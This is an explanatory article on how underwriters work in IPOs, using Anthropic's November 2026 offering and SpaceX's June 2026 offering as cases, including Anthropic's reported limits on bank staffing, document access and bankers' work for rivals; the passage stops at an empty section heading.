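# Anthropic's 2026 share offering and the terms it set for its banks

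## What underwriters do, and how the Anthropic offering ran

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its initial public offering (IPO) was the largest on record, ahead of SpaceX's in June. On 22 November, three days after the shares began trading, Wang and Vinn (2026) reported in the Reuters article *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* that Anthropic had put unusual limits on the banks selling its shares. It had told some of them to use only four bankers each, had shared documents through software that logged who opened which page, and had asked some bank officers to agree that core deal staff would not work with rival companies for six months. People close to the deal complained to Reuters about how it had run, although the banks had together earned more than half a billion dollars from it.

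How odd these terms were depends on what banks ordinarily do in an IPO, and on which decisions ordinarily belong to them.

### Why companies list, and what stands in the way

An IPO is a company's first sale of its shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange and anyone with a brokerage account can buy them. Until then a company raises money from a fairly narrow circle of venture funds, large institutions, other companies and its own staff. Fortune (2026), writing in June about the plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, gave the two usual reasons for listing: the company can reach the widest possible range of investors, and early backers and employees can more easily turn their stakes into money. The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley just landed Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts nearly all the weight on the second reason and holds that the biggest companies rarely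 list because they are short of cash. Anthropic's sale fits that poorly. Existing shareholders sold only about 2% of the shares in it, and the company sold the rest and kept the proceeds. (Staff and early investors can sell later, of course, now that there is a market to sell in.)

Before a company can sell shares to the public, it has to file a registration statement on Form S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement includes a prospectus for investors, which describes the business, its finances, its risks and the terms of the sale. SEC staff read drafts, check whether the company has disclosed what the law requires, and ask for changes. They don't assess whether the shares are worth buying.

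Setting the price is harder because there is no market for the shares yet. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to the Miami Herald, and by the autumn some people were suggesting $2 trillion. Much of what banks do in an IPO helps narrow that kind of gap.

### What the banks do

A company hires investment banks as underwriters to buy shares from it and resell them to investors. The buying and selling takes a day or two and follows several months of work.

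The banks first advise on when to list, how many shares to sell and which investors to approach. They also carry out due diligence, reading the company's contracts and questioning its managers and auditors, because investors can sue the banks if the prospectus is misleading. They help draft the prospectus with the company's lawyers and their own.

Executives and bankers then market the shares in a roadshow, presenting the company to fund managers over a week or so. Part of this now happens online. Anthropic put up a public website with a letter from its founders, a video in eleven chapters and a page on how to take part. Meanwhile, the banks collect orders. One fund might ask for ten million shares at up to $80, and another for five million at any price. The banks record these orders in the order book and add them up to see how many shares investors want at each price. The orders are not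 yet binding, because nobody may accept an offer to buy until the SEC has declared the registration statement effective.

When the book closes, the company and the lead banks settle the offer price. They normally set it below the highest price at which orders would cover all the shares, so that buyers have some prospect of a gain and the shares do not fall on the first morning. A company goes public once and would like a high price, while a bank deals with the same fund managers on every offering and benefits from keeping them happy. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*, reported an estimate by Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor emeritus who studies IPOs, that the company had forgone roughly $20 billion. A 17% gain comes to about $16 billion on the shares in the public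 offering, or about $20 billion including the shares that Anthropic sold privately alongside it, which may be how Ritter reached his figure. Such an estimate assumes that the shares were worth their first-day closing price. They fell 8.5% the next day, so the estimate was probably too high.

When investors want more shares than are on offer, the shares have to be allocated, and an allocation is one of the more valuable things a bank can give. The Miami Herald warned readers in June that they would almost certainly get nothing at the offer price, because large institutions and favoured clients come first. Anthropic seems to have left more room than that for individual investors. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put their portion at 20%.

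Once the price is fixed, the banks sign an underwriting agreement, buy the shares from the company at slightly less than the offer price and resell them at the offer price. The difference, called the underwriting discount, is their fee. Usually, the agreement guarantees that the company gets its money even if some investors back out, and the banks have to keep any shares they cannot sell. That risk is much smaller than one would expect from the sums involved when the order book is full. According to Wang and Vinn, investors in both the Anthropic and SpaceX offerings had asked for many times the number of shares available.

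The banks' work continues for a few weeks after trading starts. They can buy shares in the market to slow a fall in the price, which is called stabilisation. They usually also hold an option to buy extra shares from the company, called the greenshoe, which helps them do this.

### How 22 banks divided the work

In a large offering, a group of banks called a syndicate shares these jobs. Wang and Vinn attributed the size of Anthropic's syndicate to the large amount of money the company wanted to raise. When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) listed the 22 banks in four tiers. The right-hand column below gives the usual role of each tier in US offerings.

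| Tier | Banks | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| Lead book-running managers (2) | Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley | Run the offering, keep the order book, advise on price, lead on allocation |
| Book-running managers (8) | J.P. Morgan, Citigroup, Barclays, Wells Fargo, BofA, Deutsche Bank, RBC, UBS | Bring in orders from their own clients, underwrite sizeable amounts, have some say in decisions |
| Additional book-running managers (7) | BMO, BNP Paribas, Credit Agricole, Jefferies, Mizuho, MUFG, TD | Bring in orders, often from a particular region or type of investor |
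| Co-managers (5) | BTIG, Cantor, Capital One, Macquarie, Societe Generale | Underwrite small amounts, with little part in running the deal |

The pay is about as uneven as the work. Chittum (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece* that the two banks earned $113 million each.

The leads also divide work between themselves. One takes the "lead left" position, named after the top left corner of the prospectus cover, where that bank's name appears. The Chinese financial journalist 卜, relaying a Financial Times report of 5 September in *谁将赢得“史上最大IPO”投行竞赛*, wrote that the lead-left bank steers the valuation talks and decides which hedge funds, institutions and sovereign wealth funds get the largest allocations. The other lead acts as stabilisation agent and oversees the first days of trading. The Financial Times expected Morgan Stanley to take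 lead left and Goldman Sachs the stabilisation role, the reverse of their positions at SpaceX, but its sources cautioned that Morgan Stanley's appointment was not final. Anthropic's closing announcement lists Goldman Sachs first, but that does not settle which bank took lead left, because the order may be alphabetical.

Custom determines much of who controls what in an offering. The company chooses whether and when to list and which banks to hire, and its board can refuse a price until the company signs. It also decides what to show the banks, although they can decline to sign if they have seen too little. The banks ordinarily keep the order book, recommend a price and propose the allocations, and the company can object. Each bank also ordinarily picks its own team, keeps its own copies of the documents and decides which other clients to serve, within its own rules on conflicts of interest.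 Several of the terms that Reuters described concern these internal matters. Companies have always bargained hard over prices and fees, but telling a bank how many people it may put on the job, or which clients they may see next spring, is a different sort of demand.

### From first talks to closing

Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic was already in early talks with banks in March about leading roles, and that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley were the expected candidates. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. Companies of this size commonly start this way so that the SEC can review the draft before competitors can read it.

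Two days later, Reuters' *Anthropic Picks Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs To Lead IPO* named the lead banks, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg named the same two that day, with JPMorgan also involved, according to PYMNTS's *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs Land Anthropic IPO*. A Bloomberg report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried on 21 August still named only those three banks. In September Banking Exchange, also drawing on the Financial Times, expected Citigroup and Barclays to join them. Both had already provided financing to Anthropic, as had JPMorgan.

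The S-1 became public on 26 October. Anthropic (2026) had not yet set the number of shares or the price range, which is normal for a first public filing. SEC policy has required companies that begin confidentially to publish their registration statement at least 15 days before the roadshow, and Anthropic launched its roadshow exactly 15 days later, on 10 November. The launch notice (Anthropic, 2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Nolan (2026) pointed out that even the top of that range valued the company at no more than $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion of a few weeks before.

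Demand then pushed up the price and size of the offering. On 18 November the SEC declared the registration statement effective, and Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83, five dollars above the top of the range, for 980 million shares. All 155 million added shares came from the company. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT, and the offering closed on 20 November, when the shares and the money changed hands.

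Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. The underwriters also used their option to buy 147 million extra shares in full, which added $12.2 billion and brought the total to 1.127 billion shares and about $93.5 billion. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion of that before fees and expenses, and the selling shareholders received the remaining $2 billion or so. The $119.5 billion figure in the company's closing announcement also includes $26.0 billion of shares that Anthropic sold at the same price in a separate private sale alongside the IPO. The buyers were seven technology companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC.

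### How anyone knows what happened behind the scenes

The share counts, prices, bank names and nearly all of the dates come from Anthropic's own announcements. There is little reason to doubt them, because a company that misstates such facts during a share sale risks a lawsuit.

Nearly everything public about the treatment of the banks comes from Wang and Vinn's investigation, whose account of the process relies on people close to the deal whom Reuters did not name. Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley declined to comment. Little can be inferred from that, because securities law limits what companies and their banks can safely say around an offering, and lawyers tend to advise them to say nothing at all.

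Some of the claims are better sourced than others. Several people told Reuters about the limit of four bankers, but only one suggested that fear of leaks was the likely reason. The same person said the banks had found a way around the limit. It is also unclear how widely the restrictions applied. Anthropic gave the four-banker instruction to "some" of its 22 underwriters and proposed the agreement about rivals to "some" senior officers, but Wang and Vinn gave no number for either.

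It also matters who was talking. The complaints came from people whose work the restrictions had made harder, and a banker who found the whole thing unremarkable would have had less reason to speak to a reporter. Against that, Reuters plainly had good access. Nearly four weeks before the S-1 became public, the agency had published details from a draft of it. (This also makes Reuters part of its own story, since leaks like that one were what Anthropic was trying to stop.)

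One episode was reported at the time. Parekh wrote on 11 November that someone had sent the banks a different set of terms late on 9 November and withdrawn it within hours. Wang and Vinn later described a mistaken document from the same night. Parekh took details of the final terms from Reuters and CNBC, so this account may not be independent. Still, it shows that bankers did not invent the story afterwards.

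Other articles about the restrictions may repeat the Reuters report rather than independently confirm it. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) summarised the Reuters findings for The Next Web a day later, under a headline stating that Anthropic had kept its bankers off OpenAI work for six months. Wang and Vinn had made the narrower claim that Anthropic asked some bank officers to sign an agreement to that effect, and that at least one banker declined. They did not report how many signed, or whether anyone has turned down work because of it.

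## How SpaceX dictated terms to its banks in June 2026

Wang and Vinn described Anthropic's offering as the second of its kind in a year. The first was SpaceX's, which held the record for five months. SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, makes rockets, runs the Starlink satellite network, and has developed AI models since merging with xAI in February. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led its offering, as they later led Anthropic's. People close to the SpaceX deal said Musk's team had dictated terms at every stage.

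There are two detailed accounts of SpaceX's offering. Echo Wang's Reuters article, *How Musk's tactics left investors clamoring for SpaceX stock and ignoring risks*, focuses on how much control the banks gave up. Wang also co-wrote the November Reuters article, so the two are not independent. The Financial Times' *How Wall Street pulled off the biggest IPO in history for SpaceX* relies on interviews with several advisers, most of whom sound delighted. The Reuters and Financial Times accounts agree on the main facts, and SpaceX's filings confirm the most important one, the fixed price.

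### Joining before knowing the pay

SpaceX's banks signed on to underwrite the offering before the company had told them what it would pay, according to Wang's sources. A bank normally has some idea of its fee before it commits senior people to months of work, even if the exact figure is settled only at the end. SpaceX's banks presumably learned theirs before they were legally bound, because the underwriting agreement has to fix the underwriting discount. *SpaceX Strikes Rare Deal to Pay $0 to Bankers for IPO Greenshoe* (Natarajan, Hughes and Gillespie, 2026) reported on the first day of trading that the fee was $500 million, with nothing on the greenshoe.

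SpaceX may also have wanted the banks as customers. In April the New York Times reported that Musk was requiring banks, law firms, auditors and other advisers on the offering to buy subscriptions to Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to TechSpot, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, three of whom said that some banks had agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars a year. For most banks in the syndicate, that would have exceeded their whole fee. Reuters' *Musk asks SpaceX IPO banks to buy Grok AI subscriptions, NYT reports* (2026) repeated the report without confirming it, and Musk and SpaceX did not respond to questions. The report is probably true, because a careful newspaper had four sources for it, but it is a single report, and Wang's June account of the demands on banks does not mention Grok.

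### Order targets and lanes

In most offerings, each bank phones the funds it knows, gauges their interest and recommends how many shares each should get. With twenty-odd banks this gets wasteful, because the largest funds hear from several banks at once and a junior bank can collect a fee on orders that the lead banks would have brought in anyway.

SpaceX instead assigned banks to particular groups of investors and regions, an arrangement people in the market called "lanes". Five people familiar with the matter told Wang that it also set the size of the orders some banks had to fill, in some cases a few billion dollars, and told them what types of investor to bring. An even split of a $75 billion offering among 23 banks would be about $3.3 billion each, so a target of a few billion was not outlandish for a large bank. Wang did not report whether a bank faced any consequences for missing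 its target.

A person familiar with the deal told Wang that the lanes were meant to make every bank do its fair share and answer for a defined piece of the work. This seems reasonable, particularly given where SpaceX wanted to sell. *SpaceX $75 billion IPO* (2026), from Davis Polk, a law firm that worked on the deal, calls it the first American IPO with simultaneous public offerings in Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. Selling to individuals in each of those places takes local paperwork and local brokers, and someone must decide which bank covers which country. Banks often have regional roles in large offerings, but here SpaceX assigned the regions and attached numbers to them itself, which the lead banks would ordinarily do.

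SpaceX also decided how much of the offering should go to individual investors. Its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told the whole syndicate at an online meeting on 6 April that the large retail portion was intentional, because those investors had supported SpaceX and Musk for a long time. The company had told the banks it planned to allocate 30%, but the final figure was about 20%, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Investors at US Brokers Got at Least One IPO Share* (2026).

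### How banks usually find a price

Investors in an IPO have a reason to keep quiet about what they would pay, since a fund that admits to valuing the shares at $24 may end up paying $24. The usual way round this is to publish a price range and collect orders against it, some of them with a price limit. Suppose a company offers 100 million shares at $18 to $20, and the book comes out like this (the figures are invented):

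| Price per share | Shares investors would buy at that price |
|---|---|
| $18 | 400 million |
| $20 | 300 million |
| $22 | 150 million |
| $24 | 80 million |

The highest price that still sells all 100 million shares is between $22 and $24. The banks would probably advise the company to raise its range, and on the last evening they might recommend $21 or $22. They would also consider who had placed the orders, because the company benefits more from a fund that holds shares for years than from one that sells on the first morning. Funds reveal their price limits early largely because doing so may get them a larger allocation. Weak demand would have lowered the price, so sceptical investors have some influence too.

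### The $135 price

At first SpaceX seemed to be planning a price range as well. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, had blanks on its cover for the bottom and top of the range. Two days later, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) replaced them with a single expected price of $135.00, for 555,555,555 shares. At that price, the shares would sell for a total of $75 less than $75 billion. Evidently SpaceX had chosen the price and the sum it wanted to raise, then calculated the number of shares from them.

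On 4 June, the day the roadshow opened, Wang (2026) reported in *Exclusive-SpaceX tells banks it won’t move its $135-a-share IPO price* that SpaceX had told its banks it was set on this figure, although Wang's sources cautioned that it could still change. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirmed the $135 price on 11 June. One banker on the deal described Musk's position to the Financial Times as "take it or leave it".

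Fixed-price offers are rare in large American offerings, though the British government sold shares in British Telecom that way in 1984. SpaceX had some information about demand before it set its price. Goldman Sachs bankers had begun sounding out large investors at Davos in January, and Bloomberg's *SpaceX Plans Site Visits for Large Investors as Mega-IPO Nears* (2026) reported plans in April to fly potential anchor investors around the company's sites in California and Texas. The banker who described the take-it-or-leave-it approach also said that Musk had listened to investors before naming his price. The banks therefore had a chance to pass on what investors told them, and they may well have influenced the price.

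The banks lost the last stage, in which investors' orders can move the price. With the price fixed at $135, an order showed how many shares a fund wanted but not the most it would pay. The quantities were not very reliable either, because a fund that expects to receive only part of its order has reason to ask for more than it wants. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Is Well Oversubscribed With $10 Billion Orders* (2026) reported that several institutions had each ordered about $10 billion or more, and eight such orders would have covered the whole offering. The Financial Times put total orders at three times the shares on offer. The investment chief of a small hedge fund told the newspaper that the fund had asked for $200 million of shares and received about $80 million. The banks had first wanted to see the cash in the fund's account, which looks like an attempt to weed out padded orders. No bank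 had asked this investor for that in dozens of earlier IPOs.

The fixed price also gave the banks less bargaining power with SpaceX. In an ordinary offering, the lead banks can tell the company on the final evening that the order book will not support the price it wants, and the company has to take this seriously because the banks have been talking to the funds. SpaceX's banks could report only whether there were enough orders at $135. If there had been too few, SpaceX would have had to lower the price or postpone. The banks took on little extra risk, however, because they sign the underwriting agreement only after seeing the order book.

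SpaceX's roadshow was short, and a long one is less informative when the price is fixed. It opened on a Thursday, and the banks expected to stop taking institutional orders the following Wednesday. In May, a person familiar with the deal had told ION Analytics that a one-week roadshow would be unprecedented for an offering this large, as Uber and Airbnb had both taken two weeks. Musk also set the date, insisting that the offering coincide with a planetary conjunction in early June, according to the Financial Times.

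### Who received the shares

SpaceX's executives were more involved in allocating shares than a company's executives usually are. On the night of 10 June, SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell and Johnsen reviewed the biggest orders at Goldman Sachs until after midnight, with Musk on video, and moved shares among Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds and large American institutions. More than 20 investors each received over $1 billion in shares. About 70% of the offering went to sovereign wealth funds, long-term fund managers and longtime friends of Musk, and about 10% went to hedge funds.

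This continued SpaceX's practice as a private company, when it interviewed prospective shareholders at its headquarters and Musk personally approved them. One fund manager told Wang that it felt more like SpaceX was interviewing the fund than the other way around.

Investors in South Korea received no shares. The prospectus listed Mirae Asset Securities, a Korean broker, as underwriting 2,314,815 shares, worth about $312 million at the offer price, according to *'Zero Allocation' Notified via Email... Aftershocks of 'Korea Passing' in SpaceX IPO* (Yoo, 2026). Mirae took orders from Korean clients but received no shares to sell to them in the final allocation, as *Goldman Sachs' shifting allocation of SpaceX IPO shares* (Financial News, 2026) also reported. Both Korean outlets attributed the decision to Goldman Sachs, but it is unclear whether the bank was acting on SpaceX's instructions.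 If it wasn't, the lead underwriter still had considerable power over a junior one, whatever it had conceded to SpaceX.

### The banks on the lower rungs

SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering* (2026) listed ten book-running managers and 13 co-managers, whose roles are always small. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Leaves Some Banks Peeved at Junior Roles in IPO Lineup* (2026) reported that some of the co-managers, including Société Générale and Mizuho, had learned only in the preceding weeks that they would be co-managers, with relatively small fees and no credit for the deal. The fees turned out to be about $2 million each. Credit matters because banks use rankings of past offerings to win new ones.

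Nearly all the banks stayed despite SpaceX's terms. Ramesh (2026), in *Smaller lenders sidelined as SpaceX prepares historic IPO*, pointed out that even a secondary role can strengthen a bank's relationship with a large client and lead to later business. Allen & Company was among the 23 banks listed at the launch on 4 June but not among the 22 in SpaceX's closing announcement, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Neither announcement gives a reason.

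Anthropic handed out titles more generously. It had only five co-managers, and it made Mizuho a book-running manager.

### What SpaceX kept from its advisers

Bankers also complained that SpaceX had kept financial and other information private, making it hard for advisers to do their jobs. Wang and Vinn did not specify which documents were missing or which banks lacked them.

The complaint fits how SpaceX had treated investors for years. A fund manager who bought $10 million of its shares in 2018 got revenue and growth figures but no balance sheet, and had to go to one of SpaceX's suppliers to learn more. Private companies can generally withhold such information, but in an IPO the banks are supposed to check the prospectus, which they can't do without seeing the figures.

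Teams from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley spent about six months at SpaceX's offices near Los Angeles, working beside its staff on an open floor, and Goldman bankers led the first draft of the prospectus. These two lead banks probably saw a lot and knew far more than the rest of the syndicate, and much of the complaint about secrecy came from the other banks. Some secrecy towards junior banks is normal because they do less of the checking, but they put their names on the prospectus too.

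### Musk's publicity in the quiet period

Companies generally say little between publicly filing a prospectus and selling the shares, because the law limits how they can promote an offering. During this "quiet period", bankers and lawyers tend to keep executives away from interviews. The Information, a technology news site, gave the example of Google, whose founders' interview with Playboy came out just before its 2004 offering. Google printed the whole interview in an amended prospectus to satisfy the SEC.

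On the day SpaceX's roadshow opened, Musk spoke by video at a JPMorgan event in New York, where the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, interviewed him in front of more than 300 investors. SpaceX streamed the event on X, the social network it owns. A person who had worked on dozens of IPOs told The Information that they had never seen anything like it. Four days later, SpaceX released a video in which Musk presented an orbital data centre. PitchBook's *Countdown to launch* (2026) called this unusual for a company in its quiet period. Johnsen also gave a long interview to an investor, and the offering's website linked to it.

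None of this was necessarily illegal. Companies may use promotional material beyond the prospectus if they meet certain conditions, which can include filing it with the SEC. SpaceX filed material from the website in its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), and the SEC let the offering go ahead.

Musk caused more trouble in late May by posting details of an agreement to rent computing power to Anthropic, including that SpaceX could count on only 180 days of revenue from it. The prospectus had left this out, and SpaceX had to add it. Companies pay banks and lawyers partly to prevent such slips, but SpaceX's seem to have been unable to control their client. JPMorgan, one of the five senior underwriters, was hosting the show.

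### How the shares did

SpaceX raised about $75 billion. The underwriters then exercised their full option to buy extra shares, bringing the total to 638,888,888 shares, or $86.25 billion at the offer price. SpaceX reported lower gross proceeds of about $85.7 billion, probably because it had already subtracted the banks' fee.

SpaceX's shares closed their first day at $161.50, according to Outlook Business, almost 20% above the offer price. Anthropic's rose 17% on their first day. Two offerings are weak evidence, but they give no sign that fixing the price cost SpaceX more than following the order book would have.

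By 16 June the shares had reached $201.80, 49% above the offer price. They then fell for most of a month, and on 15 July reached $134, below the offer price for the first time. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026), attributed the fall to profit-taking, a reassessment of the company's value, and worries about interest rates and debt-funded spending on AI. SpaceX had itself borrowed $25 billion in the bond market in June. Its entry into the Nasdaq-100 obliged funds that track the index to buy the shares, but this did not stop the slide.

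Some bankers had foreseen the fall in SpaceX's shares. In May, one told ION Analytics that everyone was "secretly talking about" whether the shares could hold their value once trading began. Such doubts can lower the offer price when there is a price range, but SpaceX didn't have one. Still, it would be unfair to blame the pricing method for a fall that came a month later, when investors had turned against expensive technology shares generally.

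### What Anthropic repeated and what it did not

Some of SpaceX's terms reappeared in Anthropic's offering in November. Anthropic also paid its underwriters nothing on the greenshoe, and about a fifth of its shares went to individuals. Its banks, like SpaceX's, complained about financial information, although Wang and Vinn reported that Anthropic provided projections late, not that it withheld figures altogether.

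Anthropic sold its shares differently from SpaceX. It published a price range, raised the price when orders came in strongly, and enlarged the offering, as companies usually do. Nobody has reported that it gave banks order targets or assigned them lanes. Its reported restrictions covered how many bankers could work on the deal, how they could read the documents, and whom they could work for afterwards. No similar limits are known at SpaceX. Reporters may have missed some terms in either deal, but the contrast fits what each company seems to have worried about. SpaceX wanted its bankers to sell a large number of shares at a price it had already chosen, and it kept some of the bankers at its offices for half a year. Anthropic seems to have worried more that its bankers would pass information to reporters or competitors.

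## The six-month ban on working for rivals

People close to the deal told Wang and Vinn that Anthropic asked some senior officers at the banks to sign legal documents restricting core members of the deal team from working with rival companies for six months after the listing. This is the clearest sign of the company's worry about competitors. Trading began on 19 November 2026, so the restriction would run until about 19 May 2027. Reuters named four of the rivals: OpenAI; Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool; DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of AI models; and Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and data.

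Nobody has published the documents. Reuters used the word "including" before the four names, so the full list may be longer. It is unclear whether the list covers Google or SpaceX, which also develop AI models. The number of people who signed and any penalty for breaking the agreement are also unknown.

The ban's scope depends on what counts as working with a rival. One banker refused to sign and told Reuters how hard it was to find staff who could make the promise, which Reuters paraphrased as not to "actively cover or engage with" Anthropic's competitors. In banking, covering a company means managing the bank's relationship with it, whether or not a deal is under way. If the paraphrase is close to the documents' wording, the ban would rule out a routine lunch with OpenAI's finance chief as well as a role in OpenAI's IPO.

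It is also unclear who was making the promise. Anthropic asked senior officers to sign, but the restriction applied to the core team. An officer may have been promising that the bank would staff its deals in a certain way, or the bankers may have been making personal commitments. Some of Reuters' sources said Anthropic wanted to bind individuals, which fits either reading.

### How banks keep clients' secrets apart

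Banks had ways to keep one client's information from another long before Anthropic's offering. An underwriter learns things about its client that the client's competitors would like to know. *Sharing Underwriters with Rivals* (Asker and Ljungqvist, 2005) mentions customer lists, product launches, cash flow projections and research progress. A bank usually promises to keep such information confidential and backs the promise with information barriers. It puts different people on each client's deal, locks each team out of the other's files and forbids the teams to discuss the work. Compliance staff track who is on which team.

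By June, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each had separate teams for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Surge of US AI IPOs... Wall Street Forms Separate Teams*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. The staff who had overseen SpaceX's listing did not review OpenAI's or Anthropic's draft, because SpaceX competes with both in AI.

Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a June report carried by Inside Retail, that executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed their IPO advisers for insight into the other's plans. Some banks put up barriers in response. Since its own executives had reportedly done this, Anthropic had good reason to expect that OpenAI would question Anthropic's bankers.

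An information barrier does little about what a banker already knows. After Anthropic's offering, a banker who had spent months with its projections could ordinarily have moved on to a competitor's deal, as long as they kept Anthropic's secrets. The ban on working for rivals would prevent that for six months.

The ban is also easier to check than a promise of secrecy. Asker and Ljungqvist argued that banks probably cannot make such a promise convincing in a contract, because a client has no good way to verify it. Anthropic cannot tell whether a banker advising OpenAI on its offer price has Anthropic's numbers in mind, and the banker might not be sure either. Anthropic can much more easily find out whether that banker is on OpenAI's team.

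### When a whole bank picks a side

Companies have often gone further than asking for barriers and refused to share a bank with a competitor. In *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets*, Asker and Ljungqvist (2008) retell the story of a chief executive who warned a banker pitching for business not to talk to competitors. The banker already worked closely with one of them and gave up on the pitch. In 1987 Citicorp asked its investment bank, First Boston, to leave the underwriting syndicate of a competitor, Manufacturers Hanover. First Boston denied there was a conflict.

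Wang and Vinn gave two more recent examples, the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft and the property websites Trulia and Zillow, and wrote that banks could simply choose which rival to work for. The property websites are a weak test of this claim. Zillow listed in July 2011 and Trulia in September 2012, so a six-month restriction on Zillow's bankers would have expired well before Trulia's offering.

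Uber and Lyft make a better comparison because they listed six weeks apart in 2019. JPMorgan, Credit Suisse and Jefferies led Lyft's offering, one of the year's biggest technology IPOs. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, two of the strongest banks in that field, had decided out of loyalty to Uber not to seek a leading role, according to a Reuters report on NDTV. City A.M.'s *Lyft onboards JP Morgan, Credit Suisse and Jefferies to lead its IPO* instead describes the two banks as "ruled out" because of their ties to Uber.

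Lyft and Uber still shared some lower-ranked banks. Business Insider counted 29 underwriters on each offering and found 11 that had worked on both, despite what people familiar with the process called strict rules. The highest-ranked of the 11 was RBC, sixth on Lyft's list and seventh on Uber's, and most of the others were small firms. The overlap was probably tolerable because it is mainly the lead bank that has a company's confidential information, as Asker and Ljungqvist noted in their 2005 paper.

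Uber and Lyft each used 29 underwriters, seven more than Anthropic, which doesn't fit one part of Reuters' explanation. Wang and Vinn wrote that banks could pick a side in 2019 partly because the deals were smaller and needed fewer banks. The deals were smaller, as Uber raised about $8 billion and Lyft a little over $2 billion, against Anthropic's $93.5 billion. But Anthropic needed more of the big banks, not more banks overall. It hired nearly all of the main banks from both sides of the 2019 contest, and in July the Miami Herald listed four of them as working for OpenAI too.

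| Bank | Role in 2019 | Role in Anthropic's offering | Listed as working for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Led Uber's | Lead book-running manager | Yes |
| Goldman Sachs | Led Uber's | Lead book-running manager | Yes |
| Citigroup | Second tier at Uber | Book-running manager | Yes |
| Bank of America | Second tier at Uber | Book-running manager | No |
| Barclays | Second tier at Uber | Book-running manager | No |
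| Allen & Company | Second tier at Uber | None | No |
| JPMorgan | Led Lyft's | Book-running manager | Yes |
| Credit Suisse | Led Lyft's | Book-running manager, as part of UBS since 2023 | No |
| Jefferies | Led Lyft's | Additional book-running manager | No |

If Anthropic had barred its banks from working for OpenAI altogether, OpenAI would have had to raise money without most of Wall Street. The banks would have been very unlikely to agree to such a ban. OpenAI was considering a valuation of around $1 trillion, and the fees on an offering that size would have been worth far more to a large bank than most places in Anthropic's syndicate, so Anthropic might have lost some banks to OpenAI.

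### Do companies really fear leaks through their banks?

A company might avoid a rival's bank for reasons unrelated to leaks. The bank's technology team has limited time, and the company might not want to compete for it. The bank might also help one client take over another. Asker and Ljungqvist tried to separate these reasons from the fear of leaks, using share and bond sales by large American companies between 1975 and 2003.

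Few banks had more than one client among the largest companies in an industry. Some of that is chance, since on average only two or three of an industry's ten largest companies were selling securities, and they could easily have had different banks. Bank mergers provide better evidence. When a company's bank merged with one that served a large company in the same industry, the company became about thirty percentage points more likely to switch banks. Only 12 of the 202 mergers involved an overlap among large share-selling clients, so the estimate for share sales is based on few cases.

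Asker and Ljungqvist's test using deregulation bears more directly on Anthropic. They found that companies in regulated industries did not mind sharing a bank until deregulation made them competitors. Before then, two electricity companies with separate regional monopolies might have competed for a banker's time, but they had little reason to hide their plans from each other. The change is therefore hard to explain as a worry about overstretched bankers. The economists conceded in 2005 that they had no "smoking gun", but fear of leaks fits their results better than the alternatives do.

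They also found that companies were keener to hire a bank that had recently lost a competitor's business. Such a bank still knows a lot about its former client and has less reason to protect it. This may explain why the restriction was to continue after the listing. By then Anthropic's bankers had finished the job and earned their fee, and OpenAI's offering was an obvious next piece of work. (The comparison is not exact, because most of these banks presumably hope to work for Anthropic again.)

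### Why the restriction fell on individual bankers

Some sources told Wang and Vinn that Anthropic sought to bind individuals because of the syndicate's size. The company needed the large banks and could not expect them to turn OpenAI away, so it asked to restrict only the people who knew most about its business.

By October 2018, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had passed up the leading roles at Lyft entirely. Anthropic's terms are milder for a bank, which still collects the underwriting fee and can work for OpenAI with other staff. The bankers themselves fare worse, because a senior banker's value to the bank lies largely in knowing the people who run a handful of companies, and six months is long enough for a colleague to take over those relationships.

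Under the restriction, the bankers would stay at their banks and leave certain clients to others. Reuters put it under a heading about "non-competes", which can mislead. A non-compete clause is normally an employee's promise not to join or start a competitor after leaving, and Anthropic does not employ these bankers. The restriction is more like one in management consulting, where a client sometimes asks the consultants on its project not to work for its competitors for a while afterwards.

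Venture capital firms, by contrast, have become more willing to back direct competitors. They used to avoid doing so because they saw a conflict of interest, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in September that at least 95 investors had put money into both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has therefore tolerated considerable overlap among its backers. Some of them may know as much about its plans as a junior underwriter does, although an investor loses money if a leak hurts the company.

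### Three hard cases

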